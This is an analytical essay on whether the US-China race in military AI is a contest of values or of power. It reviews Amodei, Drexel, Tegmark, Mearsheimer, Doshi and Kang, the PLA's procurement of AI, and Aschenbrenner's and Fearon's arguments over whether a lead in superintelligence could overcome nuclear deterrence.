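Amodei has developed the value-based argument further than almost anyone else in the AI industry. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use this advantage to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Its opponents would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

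In *The Adolescence of Technology* he describes what he fears autocracies would do with such technology. He imagines AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and could direct millions of armed drones, interpret all the world's electronic communications, win people over with propaganda tailored to each of them, and advise a ruler on strategy. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Machines might not refuse, so a population could lose any realistic chance of overthrowing its rulers.

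Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of dangers because China combines advanced AI, autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. He supports arming them, but "carefully and within limits", and would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He therefore does not assume that an American lead would be harmless.

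The essay also contains an argument about power that would apply to any rival. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with far better AI, which might find missile submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks each generation of AI could help build the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. His values shape his view of who should gain that lead, and they also explain why a stable balance between two well-armed blocs would not satisfy him. Even if neither could conquer the other, he writes, people inside the autocratic bloc could remain trapped for good.

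Amodei revised the plan in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which suggests that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The coalition would still deny chips to adversaries and would share drones, intelligence and cyberdefences among its members. But he now stresses that less democratic countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and that ideally the whole world would join. A country's conduct would matter more than its form of government. Even so, a government that relies on censorship and surveillance to stay in power would expect to lose power if it met those standards.

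He is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but thinks limits on AI-assisted biological weapons have some chance because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". This shared interest alone makes the rivalry mixed-motive, and the same reasoning ought to extend to AI in nuclear warning systems.

The American government may not want to share AI even with its friends. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the day after Amodei's essay came out, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its two newest models. Such restrictions would make it hard to build a coalition whose members expect to share the benefits of AI.

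### Drexel's case for superiority

Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, takes a more diplomatic approach but reaches a similar conclusion. His *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) examines four areas that AI competition could transform: the norms of war, the power of the state, human genetics, and catastrophic risks such as AI failures in biology or nuclear command. Drexel considers whether Washington and Beijing might cooperate in each area, and thinks they should but mostly won't.

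Drexel's evidence about values is strongest on state power. China has invested heavily in AI for surveillance and control, has a captive market for it at home, and exports it through its Digital Silk Road programme. He says much less about what China would do with a military lead, and describes both countries as seeking one. He cites Chinese genetic research and reproductive policies that he considers grotesque. On catastrophic risks, he worries most about a weak safety culture in Chinese AI development, despite the government's regulations.

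He infers from this that even near-equality with China would be dangerous. He argues that two evenly matched rivals, one of them uncooperative, would lower each other's standards, so the United States must pursue "decisive technical superiority". He adds that a race is already under way and that there is no better feasible alternative.

The inference has a gap, because if China's developers cut corners now, falling further behind would give them more reason to do so. American superiority would also have to be large enough, and last long enough, for Washington to set the standards alone. Drexel notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived. He also finds that American companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian uses of technology and sometimes support them, which complicates his picture of two opposed systems.

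Still, Drexel is open to some compromise. He wants Washington to keep promoting norms on responsible military AI and on AI in nuclear command, and to pursue AI safety more discreetly. He objects to relying on agreements mainly because he expects little from them, and a few working agreements could change his mind about that without changing his view of the Chinese government.

### Replies to the value-based case

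In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues that Amodei has misdescribed the race. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes. He considers the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a suicide race because he expects developers to build AGI before they know how to control it. If nobody controls the winning system, it makes no difference whether a democracy or an autocracy built it. He also argues that an American race for dominance virtually guarantees a Chinese one.

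Tegmark proposes that each country adopt safety standards for AI out of its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Developers could go ahead with controllable "tool AI", but AGI would have to wait until its makers could show that it was safe. Once the United States and China had both adopted such standards, they would have reason to press all other countries to do the same.

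Amodei and Tegmark both want to avoid an AI dictatorship and a loss of control over AI, but they disagree about which is likelier and how racing changes the odds. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of autocratic domination from 40 to 10 per cent, and that domination would be 60 per cent as bad as losing control of AI. Racing is then worthwhile if it raises the risk of losing control by less than 18 percentage points, which is 60 per cent of 30. Someone who saw China as an ordinary rival might think defeat by it only 20 per cent as bad as losing control, which would lower the limit to 6 points. The figures are made up, but they show how beliefs about values affect how much technical risk a person will accept.

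Tegmark's objection is strong if AGI is close and hard to control. It applies much less to the weapons that most military spending currently goes to. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, since commanders do not want to lose control of it, so his argument that racing to AGI is suicidal gives the Pentagon no reason to stop buying drone swarms. It also does not help with a war over Taiwan.

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney objects to the way Americans talk about the contest. She examined coverage of the "AI arms race" from 2022 and 2023, mostly in American media, and found that writers often treated the rivalry as a clash between civilisations. A journalist who had worked with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and the supposed docility of Chinese citizens. Richard Moore, an American general, contrasted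 the Judeo-Christian "moral compass" of his society with countries that he said lacked one. If the rivalry comes from differences between civilisations, no change of policy or government could remove them, and cooperation looks hopeless.

McInerney links this language to a longer history of American fear of Asia and to its effects on people. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. She cites an MIT Technology Review investigation, which found that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

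Her method can show that civilisational language exists and what it implies, but not how common it is or whether it changes policy. She accepts that criticism of the Chinese government's repression is legitimate, so her paper does not rebut Amodei's fears about surveillance. But it does undermine the inference from "the Chinese government is autocratic" to "the Chinese are different". Taiwan, a democracy with a largely Chinese cultural heritage, is a counterexample. Amodei mostly avoids this inference and says that Chinese citizens would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Palantir's executives are less careful. *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (Karpf, 2026) quotes their claim that some cultures are "dysfunctional and regressive", which concerns peoples and not just governments.

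Other critics question how well "democracy" describes the American side. A writer for Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and objects to his helping arm a government that had itself just invaded a sovereign country. Amodei would presumably reply that this is why he wants limits, but the limits he proposes mostly restrict what a democracy does to its own citizens and would do little to reassure a foreign government that fears attack.

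### The case without values

The best-known argument for arming that does not depend on values comes from John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that no world government protects states from one another, every great power can do the others serious harm, and none can be certain what the others intend. The safest course for each is therefore to become as strong as possible relative to its rivals. This theory, which he calls offensive realism, makes no exception for democracies. He expects China to try to dominate Asia for the same reasons that the United States came to dominate the Western Hemisphere.

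If AI lets one side find and hit targets faster, a state without it becomes weaker relative to its rivals, and it can't rely on their good intentions. That gives it a reason to adopt military AI whatever its rivals' values are, because any rival's lead is dangerous. An American lead isn't harmless either, since other states have as much reason to fear American power as Americans have to fear theirs.

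American reactions to Japan in the 1980s give some support to this view. McInerney points out that Japan's technological rise greatly alarmed Americans even though Japan was a democracy and an ally. She attributes the alarm largely to racism, and a realist would attribute it to power, but on either account autocracy was not the cause.

Mearsheimer also thinks that dominating the world is practically impossible, because oceans make it hard to send and supply conquering armies. The most a great power can realistically do is dominate its own region and stop any rival from dominating another. That gives Washington a limited aim in Asia, and it could have enough military AI for that even if China remained autocratic, well armed and good at AI. It would also have more freedom to bargain. The United States allied with Stalin against Hitler, and from the early 1970s it worked with Mao's China against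 the Soviet Union.

| | Value contest | Balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| How much military AI is enough? | Enough to outmatch autocracies and contain them | Enough to stop China dominating Asia |
| Could Washington trade chips for a concession? | Hardly ever | Yes, if the balance did not suffer |
| Could it agree limits on AI in nuclear command? | Yes, but distrust of the regime is an obstacle | Yes, if it could detect cheating or cheating brought little advantage |
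| Who can be an ally? | States that accept shared standards | Any state that fears the same rival |
| Would a democratic China still be a rival? | Probably not | Yes |

Mearsheimer's offensive realism isn't a peaceful doctrine. Its bleakest feature is that it offers no hope that the rivalry will end if China changes, while someone who sees a contest of values can hope for that. Mearsheimer also expects worries about cheating and relative gains to keep cooperation limited. Removing values from the argument makes bargains easier to consider, but it can imply that the rivalry is permanent.

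Charles Glaser, another realist, thinks that states' motives matter more than Mearsheimer allows. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's military advantages and showing resolve. With an insecure state, policymakers have to take the security dilemma into account. Either motive can drive an autocracy or a democracy, so American planners can't tell which policy to choose just from knowing that China is an autocracy.

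### The Trump administration's own reasons

The White House's National Security Strategy of November 2025 argues mostly from power and trade. It says the United States does not want to impose democracy on other countries and seeks peaceful commercial relations with them. It treats China largely as an economic problem, to be solved by rebalancing trade and protecting supply chains. It aims to deter a war over Taiwan, preferably by keeping American forces superior. The strategy also calls for American technology and standards to lead the world in AI, for prosperity and influence more than liberty. Its sharpest language about values concerns Europe, whose governments it accuses of suppressing free speech and letting their civilisation decline.

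The National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon released in January 2026, frames the rivalry even less as a contest between value systems. According to the document, the United States does not seek to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, and American aims do not require regime change there. The stated aims are to stop China from dominating the United States or its allies, and to reach a peace that Beijing could also accept. Much of this is consistent with Mearsheimer's realism.

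Such documents are partly diplomacy, and the administration was pursuing a trade deal with Xi Jinping when it published them. But it did not cite the evils of autocracy to justify its military plans, even while asking for tens of billions of dollars for drones, which is good evidence that the case for spending doesn't need that argument. The case based on power has its own problem. The two strategies call for both a balance of power in Asia and clear military superiority around Taiwan, and the amount of AI-enabled force that would give American commanders confidence in the strait may be more than Beijing can accept.

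## Is a rival's ideology a good guide to its aims?

Charles Glaser's advice, to deter greedy states and avoid frightening insecure ones, helps only a government that knows which kind it faces. Many American officials believe they can tell from China's ideology. They think the Chinese Communist Party is determined to replace the United States as the leading power, so any coexistence would be temporary. This belief also supports the premise that rivals will build military AI whatever Washington does, because a government with fixed and expansive aims would not slow down in return for American restraint. Scholars of China disagree about whether the Party has such aims, even though they read many of the same speeches.

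### Displacement short of war

Rush Doshi's *The long game* (2021) makes the fullest case that China's aims are expansive. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argues that since the end of the Cold War China has had a grand strategy, meaning a deliberate plan that coordinates military, economic and political tools. A leading state, he writes, controls others by coercing them, rewarding them and convincing them that its leadership is legitimate. A rising state that wants to replace it without a war first blunts that control and then builds its own, starting close to home. On his account, Beijing changed strategy whenever events changed its view of American power.

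| Period | China's strategy | Events behind it | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2008 | Blunt American influence in Asia | Tiananmen Square, the Gulf War, the Soviet collapse | Weapons to thwart American forces, seats in regional institutions |
| 2008–2016 | Build a Chinese-led order in Asia | The global financial crisis | Forces able to intervene in the region, Belt and Road loans and construction |
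| Since 2016 | Do both worldwide | Brexit, Trump's election, the pandemic | Global governance, technological leadership, a global military presence |

Doshi collected memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese online sellers. He used them to track the set phrases that the Party uses to record an internal consensus. *Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (2021), an excerpt from the book, traces one of them. Yuan Peng, a researcher at a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in 2009 that the financial crisis was producing "great changes unseen in a century". The phrase then almost disappeared until a week before Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when the diplomat Yang Jiechi used a version of it. Xi Jinping took it up at a conference of ambassadors late that year. He has since told officials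 to keep both these changes and China's "great rejuvenation" in mind as "the basic starting point of our planning work".

The Party aims to achieve rejuvenation by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Doshi takes this to mean overtaking the United States. Zhang Yunling, a fairly liberal academic who has advised the foreign ministry, expected China to rank first in overall strength by about 2050. The state news agency Xinhua predicted in an editorial that China would "re-ascend to the top of the world".

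The phrase's sudden rise in 2017 is good evidence that Chinese leaders saw the United States weakening and thought this gave them an opening. The evidence about their final goal is thinner. Doshi concedes that Xi's language about American decline is often oblique, and the bluntest statements Doshi quotes come from academics and editorial writers, who may have been trying to please. A country can also rank first in strength without commanding others. A 2019 government white paper that Doshi quotes described the world as already too multipolar for any single country or bloc to dominate.

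Doshi goes on to say that a Chinese-led order might eventually include the withdrawal of American troops from Japan and South Korea, unification with Taiwan, Chinese leadership in AI, and Chinese bases around the world. Some of this is happening. Andrew Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) highlights a finding from the Pentagon's latest annual report on China's military that a facility at Ream in Cambodia is now operational. But one facility in Cambodia is consistent with regional ambitions as well as global ones.

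Even Doshi argues that China seeks to displace the United States "short of war". *Beijing's global opposition campaign*, a journal article on rising powers, compares China to an opposition party that campaigns with slogans, manifestos and coalitions because a great-power war would now do too much damage. A government with such a plan would want AI-enabled weapons that made American fleets near China vulnerable. It would also have strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, which could ruin the plan. Doshi's thesis therefore gives reason to expect a long and serious rivalry, but it doesn't rule out coexistence. He advises contesting China's ambitions without matching it "dollar-for-dollar, ship-for-ship, or loan-for-loan".

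### A China that mostly wants what it claims

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) argue in *What Does China Want?* that China is a status quo power, more worried about its own stability than about expanding. They used computer-assisted text analysis on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. Their main sources were the Party's flagship newspaper People's Daily, its policy magazine Qiushi, and speeches by senior officials. They focused on three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

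*What China Doesn't Want* (2025) reports that "rise of the East, decline of the West", a phrase American analysts often cite as a sign of ambition, had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. When Xi used it, he often added that China did not intend to change or replace the United States. Between 2012 and 2024 he gave 176 speeches that referred to the United States, and their dominant theme was cooperation. The essay also reports a close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers, in Chinese and English, which found no wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

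Kang and colleagues quote Li Hongzhang, a Qing dynasty official, telling Japanese negotiators in 1895 that China could not cede Taiwan. The anti-communist Nationalists claimed the island during the Second World War, and Mao claimed it after them. Because all three governments wanted Taiwan, communism explains little about the Chinese aim most likely to cause a war. A democratic Chinese government might well want the island too.

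Kang and colleagues also point to territory that Beijing has given up. The Qing empire covered 13 million square kilometres at its height. China covers about 9.4 million today and does not claim most of the lost land. In the 1960s it gave North Korea the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. In 1957 it removed two dashes from the line that marks its South China Sea claims on its maps, which many observers took as a friendly gesture to communist North Vietnam.

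The border deals are better evidence than the word counts, because China gave up something valuable to make them. But they are selective evidence, since most settled land borders with weaker neighbours. At sea, China has built military outposts on disputed islands, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge but treat as one country's part in a messy regional dispute. The age of China's claim to Taiwan also doesn't make it easier to accommodate. Kang and colleagues conclude that American deterrence there is more likely to provoke a war than to prevent one, but a government that would want the island even if it were worthless may need to be deterred.

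### What the speeches leave out

International Security published four critical letters in reply as *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). One letter argues that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has grown along with its capabilities, and cites clashes with its neighbours as evidence. In another, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. The 2019 white paper, for example, refers to a resurgent "Cold War mentality". A search that counts friendly mentions of a country by name but misses veiled attacks on it will make a government look more cooperative than it is.

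Kang and colleagues' evidence also has a gap. The three expressions they chose do not include "great changes unseen in a century", so their counts do not address much of Doshi's evidence. The two camps reached different conclusions about China partly because they picked different phrases.

In the letter *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"* (2026), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones objects that the data show what China says it wants rather than what it actually wants. Kang and colleagues had anticipated this and answered that official statements, which also appear in primary school lessons, at least show what the Party wants its people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government may not itself believe what it wants its people to believe.

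The Pekingnology newsletter post *What Does China Want?* defends the three scholars by arguing that analysts who dismiss China's peaceful statements as propaganda tend to accept its threatening ones as sincere, without justification. That complaint is fair. The post also argues that a message repeated to 1.4 billion people becomes hard to contradict, which is less convincing because the Party controls the news and can change the message.

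Not all Chinese statements about ideology are reassuring. One Chinese textbook quotes Xi as saying that the two social systems are fundamentally incompatible, so the struggle with Western countries is "irreconcilable" and will be long. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the rivalry is a contest of values. But a long struggle is compatible with limits on how each side wages it. Limits would have much less appeal if Xi expected to end it quickly with a decisive blow.

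The evidence seems to best fit a middle position, in which the Party wants above all to stay in power at home and this goal shapes what it does abroad. Kaiser Kuo (2025) summarises the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss as arguing that Beijing wants a world more accommodating to its own autocracy but isn't trying to export it. This aim can still be threatening, because a government that fears democratic ideas may feel threatened by a democratic Taiwan and may see American talk of regime change as preparation for an attack.

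Preparations for war are similarly ambiguous. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) lists sharply higher spending on domestic security and record numbers of disciplined officials alongside military modernisation. The commissioners, who advise Congress, see these as rapid preparation for possible conflict. Kang and colleagues would presumably see much of this as a sign that the regime is worried about its own people.

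A country as large as China can also be dangerous without intending to be. In *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (2026), Kang and colleagues concede that China's growth forces other countries to adjust, but they distinguish this from a deliberate attempt to change the world order. That distinction may do little to reassure defence planners in Vietnam or Japan.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

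How China's armed forces are using AI is easier to establish than the Party's ultimate aims. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in stages, from mechanised forces to forces linked by information networks and then to "intelligentized" warfare. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes American analysts as writing that Beijing expects the next revolution in warfare to come when armed forces "fully integrate artificial intelligence, big data, advanced computing, and other technologies". Qi, the Peking University scholar, notes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster intelligentization. Xi wants the PLA to complete its basic modernisation by 2035 and to be world-class by mid-century.

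Procurement documents give a more detailed picture. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, focusing on AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA is testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. It also wants deepfake tools. One request was for a system to command clusters of unmanned vehicles using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Emerging Technology Observatory, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*).

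A request shows what an army wants, but a contract award is somewhat better evidence because it shows that someone agreed to supply it. Another study at CSET found 2,857 awards for AI-related work over the same two years, spread across 1,560 organisations. Eleven of the 15 largest recipients were state-owned companies or research institutes tied to the military, so the idea that China's start-ups are being forced into weapons work is only partly accurate.

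Neither kind of document proves that a system works or that units use it. CSET's researchers recommend watching for signs of operational deployment. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. A parade can impress foreigners without showing much about how well the software works, but this one suggests that the PLA has gone well beyond research.

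The PLA's purchases are weak evidence of whether China is greedy or frightened. Many of them resemble what the Pentagon is buying. Software that tracks ships could help the PLA keep an American fleet away from China's coast, but it could also help cover an invasion of Taiwan. There may be a domestic motive, too. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and China's leaders have removed many of its generals and admirals. If they doubt their officers, they have reason to want machines that check the officers' advice.

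### What China says about limits

The Chinese government has called for restraint in the same years. Its position papers ask major powers to develop military AI prudently, keep it under human control, prevent an arms race, and negotiate rules through the United Nations. Xi agreed with Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Qi finds the position papers close in spirit to American principles for responsible military AI, but he does not expect either country to risk looking weak.

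Chinese scholars are fairly frank about what they would not give up. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and says both countries should consider its possible benefits. He would rather identify specific steps AI must not take, and perhaps extend the principle of human control to other strategic weapons. In the same collection, Qi suggests that both countries pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which would reassure the weaker side.

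Qi's proposal suits China because China is the weaker side in nuclear weapons, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal. A government is more likely to keep a promise that serves its interests than one it makes out of goodwill, and American negotiators could work with Beijing's fear for its nuclear forces. The same fear may also explain part of China's rapid increase in warheads, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

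### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some of the American fear concerns AI that nobody has built. In 2024 the same congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the idea of two superpowers racing for a decisive lead in AI is largely an American story. He fears the story could become true if it leads Beijing to join the race.

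Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, sets out much of the evidence. China's AI+ plan, its main blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state-run race would probably require. The spending gap is large. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese officials tend to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, inventions whose value came from wide use. American companies have used the idea of a race to argue for contracts and against regulation.

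The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made it the company's primary objective. China also promised in its March 2026 Five-Year Plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Lu Chuanying, a scholar at Tongji University, wrote in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the new plan, although he is probably right that Beijing treats general-purpose AI as infrastructure rather than an end goal.

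Some of the evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is weaker than it looks. The American government has not pooled its companies' computing power either, yet those companies are plainly racing. Low Chinese spending may reflect a shortage of advanced chips, made worse by American export controls, more than a lack of ambition. If so, China might behave differently with plenty of chips. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon also judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024.

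Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right about the government, though it could change. American planners who assume that a Chinese state programme is already under way have very little evidence for it.

None of this shows Chinese restraint in weapons, and the PLA's purchases suggest there is little. China's preference for applying AI widely may even help it militarily, because most military AI now in use is applied AI on cheap hardware. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, like Tegmark's warning about a suicide race, counts against rushing to build AGI but has little bearing on drone swarms.

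### Russia

American writers on the AI race often quote Vladimir Putin, who told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. His remark is weak evidence of a Russian plan, because it was a prediction about a technology and many American executives have made the same prediction. Russia also lacks the chips and the companies to carry out such a plan.

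Russia's conduct is a much better guide to its aims than its ideology. In Ukraine it has used attack drones that can keep tracking a target after the operator loses contact. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a newer drone, the V2U, that carried an American-designed computing module and could search for targets on its own. Rendall and colleagues also point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating part of a nuclear launch decision, and suggest that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Russia's fear of weakness may therefore be as dangerous as its ambition, at least with nuclear weapons.

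The invasion of Ukraine also shows that a leader's own writing can be a better guide to his aims than his government's denials. Russian officials spent the winter before it denying that they planned to attack, but Putin had published an essay in July 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. Russia had abandoned communism thirty years earlier, so an analyst who relied on its official ideology would have learned little.

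### What statements can prove

A statement is evidence of an aim only if a government with that aim is more likely to make it than a government without it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is expansionist. If 95 per cent of governments with limited aims and 80 per cent of expansionist ones would talk publicly about peace, hearing such talk should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 46 per cent. A commenter on the Pekingnology post makes the same point by citing Imperial Japan, which presented its empire as a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West. Peaceful official language is therefore roughly what one would expect from either kind of government.

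A private document can be stronger evidence of a government's aims. If 40 per cent of expansionist governments would write a particular secret plan, but only 10 per cent of other governments would, finding it would raise the chance that a government is expansionist from 50 to 80 per cent. This is why Doshi looked for records of closed meetings. But the Party's censors approve most memoirs before publication, and no single document in his collection lays out the whole strategy.

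Public statements are most useful for learning what a government will not trade away. Beijing has said for decades that it will not accept an independent Taiwan, and it has staked its reputation at home on that position, so an American planner can believe it without believing anything else Xi says. Statements are much less useful for showing that a government lacks an ambition, because governments don't have to announce their ambitions. A statement made today also can't bind Xi's successors or show what China would want if it were much stronger.

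Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of its aims than what it says. China's border settlement with North Korea is some evidence against expansionist aims, because an expansionist government would have been less likely to agree to it, though China's military outposts in the South China Sea are evidence for such aims. If Beijing accepted a limit on military AI that made it give up a system the PLA wanted, that would be better evidence of restraint than speeches about cooperation.

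## Would a lead in military AI be decisive?

Even a Chinese or American government with modest aims would be dangerous if AI gave it the power to dictate to everyone else. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI will decide which states have military power, as the first premise in the case for military AI holds. Few people dispute a mild version of this premise, because armed forces that find targets faster generally fight better. The winner-takes-all view depends on a stronger claim, that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, enough to impose its will on its rivals. Most arguments for that claim concern systems far more advanced than those now on the battlefield.

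### From automated research to a disarmed rival

The best-known argument that a lead in AI would be decisive is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In one of them, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he began by observing that AI research needs no robots, because researchers read papers, think of ideas and run experiments on computers. He thought AI could match the best researchers by the end of 2027.

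Companies could then run many copies. Aschenbrenner expected them to own tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027, enough to generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips' output would equal that of nearly 200 million people. With half the chips reserved for experiments, the rest could run the equivalent of roughly 100 million researchers working day and night, compared with the few hundred a leading laboratory had.

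Better algorithms had been making AI about three times more efficient each year, which over a decade comes to a 100,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner thought the automated researchers could make a decade of such progress in a year or less. A gain of that size separated OpenAI's GPT-2, which he likened to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he likened to a smart high-school student. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any human.

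He accepted that a million times more researchers could not make progress a million times faster, because they would be waiting for chips to run their experiments. He therefore claimed only a tenfold speed-up, arguing that machines would make fewer mistakes and choose better experiments. He also allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could delay the speed-up by a couple of years. In response to the objection that ideas get harder to find, he estimated that efficiency had risen 100-fold in four years while a leading laboratory's research effort had grown perhaps tenfold. This estimate is the weakest part of his case, because laboratories' computing power also grew enormously in those years and surely produced some of the gain.

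In *The free world must prevail*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The war killed 292 coalition troops and an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring an equally lopsided victory.

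He believed it would defeat nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Tiny drones could slip across borders and sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He wrote that if progress were fast enough, a lead of only months might be decisive.

Each step depends on the one before. Someone who gave each of four steps (automated research, a rapid jump in capability, revolutionary weapons and a disarmed nuclear rival) a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole chain 24 per cent. That is less than even odds, but very high for something so drastic.

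Events since 2024 have supported the early steps more than the late ones. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. Its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's work. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast is evidence about automated research and perhaps about a rapid jump, but it has little bearing on whether anyone could find every Chinese submarine.

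*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his date-specific forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He expected the US government to guard its AI more and more tightly, but it has since loosened export controls and let commercial deals go ahead.

### Why nuclear weapons are hard to cancel

Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even superintelligence would be unlikely to let one state safely invade another that has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a government had to beat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear weapons removed that condition. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it extremely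 dangerous to invade.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader in AI would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them in flight. If the rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to work as planned on the first try, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. Fearon doubts that any intelligence could estimate its own odds of success under those conditions.

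Meanwhile, the threatened state would adapt. To guard against hacking, it could isolate its nuclear command systems more strictly from other networks. It could confuse sensors with decoys, or have generals choose the direction of an attack by tossing a coin, so that no computer could predict it from the information available. If missile submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the other country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to avoid missile defences.

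These countermeasures are convincing for a state that has time to adopt them, but some would come too late if AI improved enormously within months. The attacker would also need time to manufacture swarms of drones and thousands of interceptors, however, and a rival would probably notice. Fearon is less persuasive on how safe the countermeasures would be, though he concedes that restoring deterrence could bring new dangers. Hidden bombs in foreign cities, or missiles that ignore all signals after launch, would preserve deterrence but make an accident much harder to stop.

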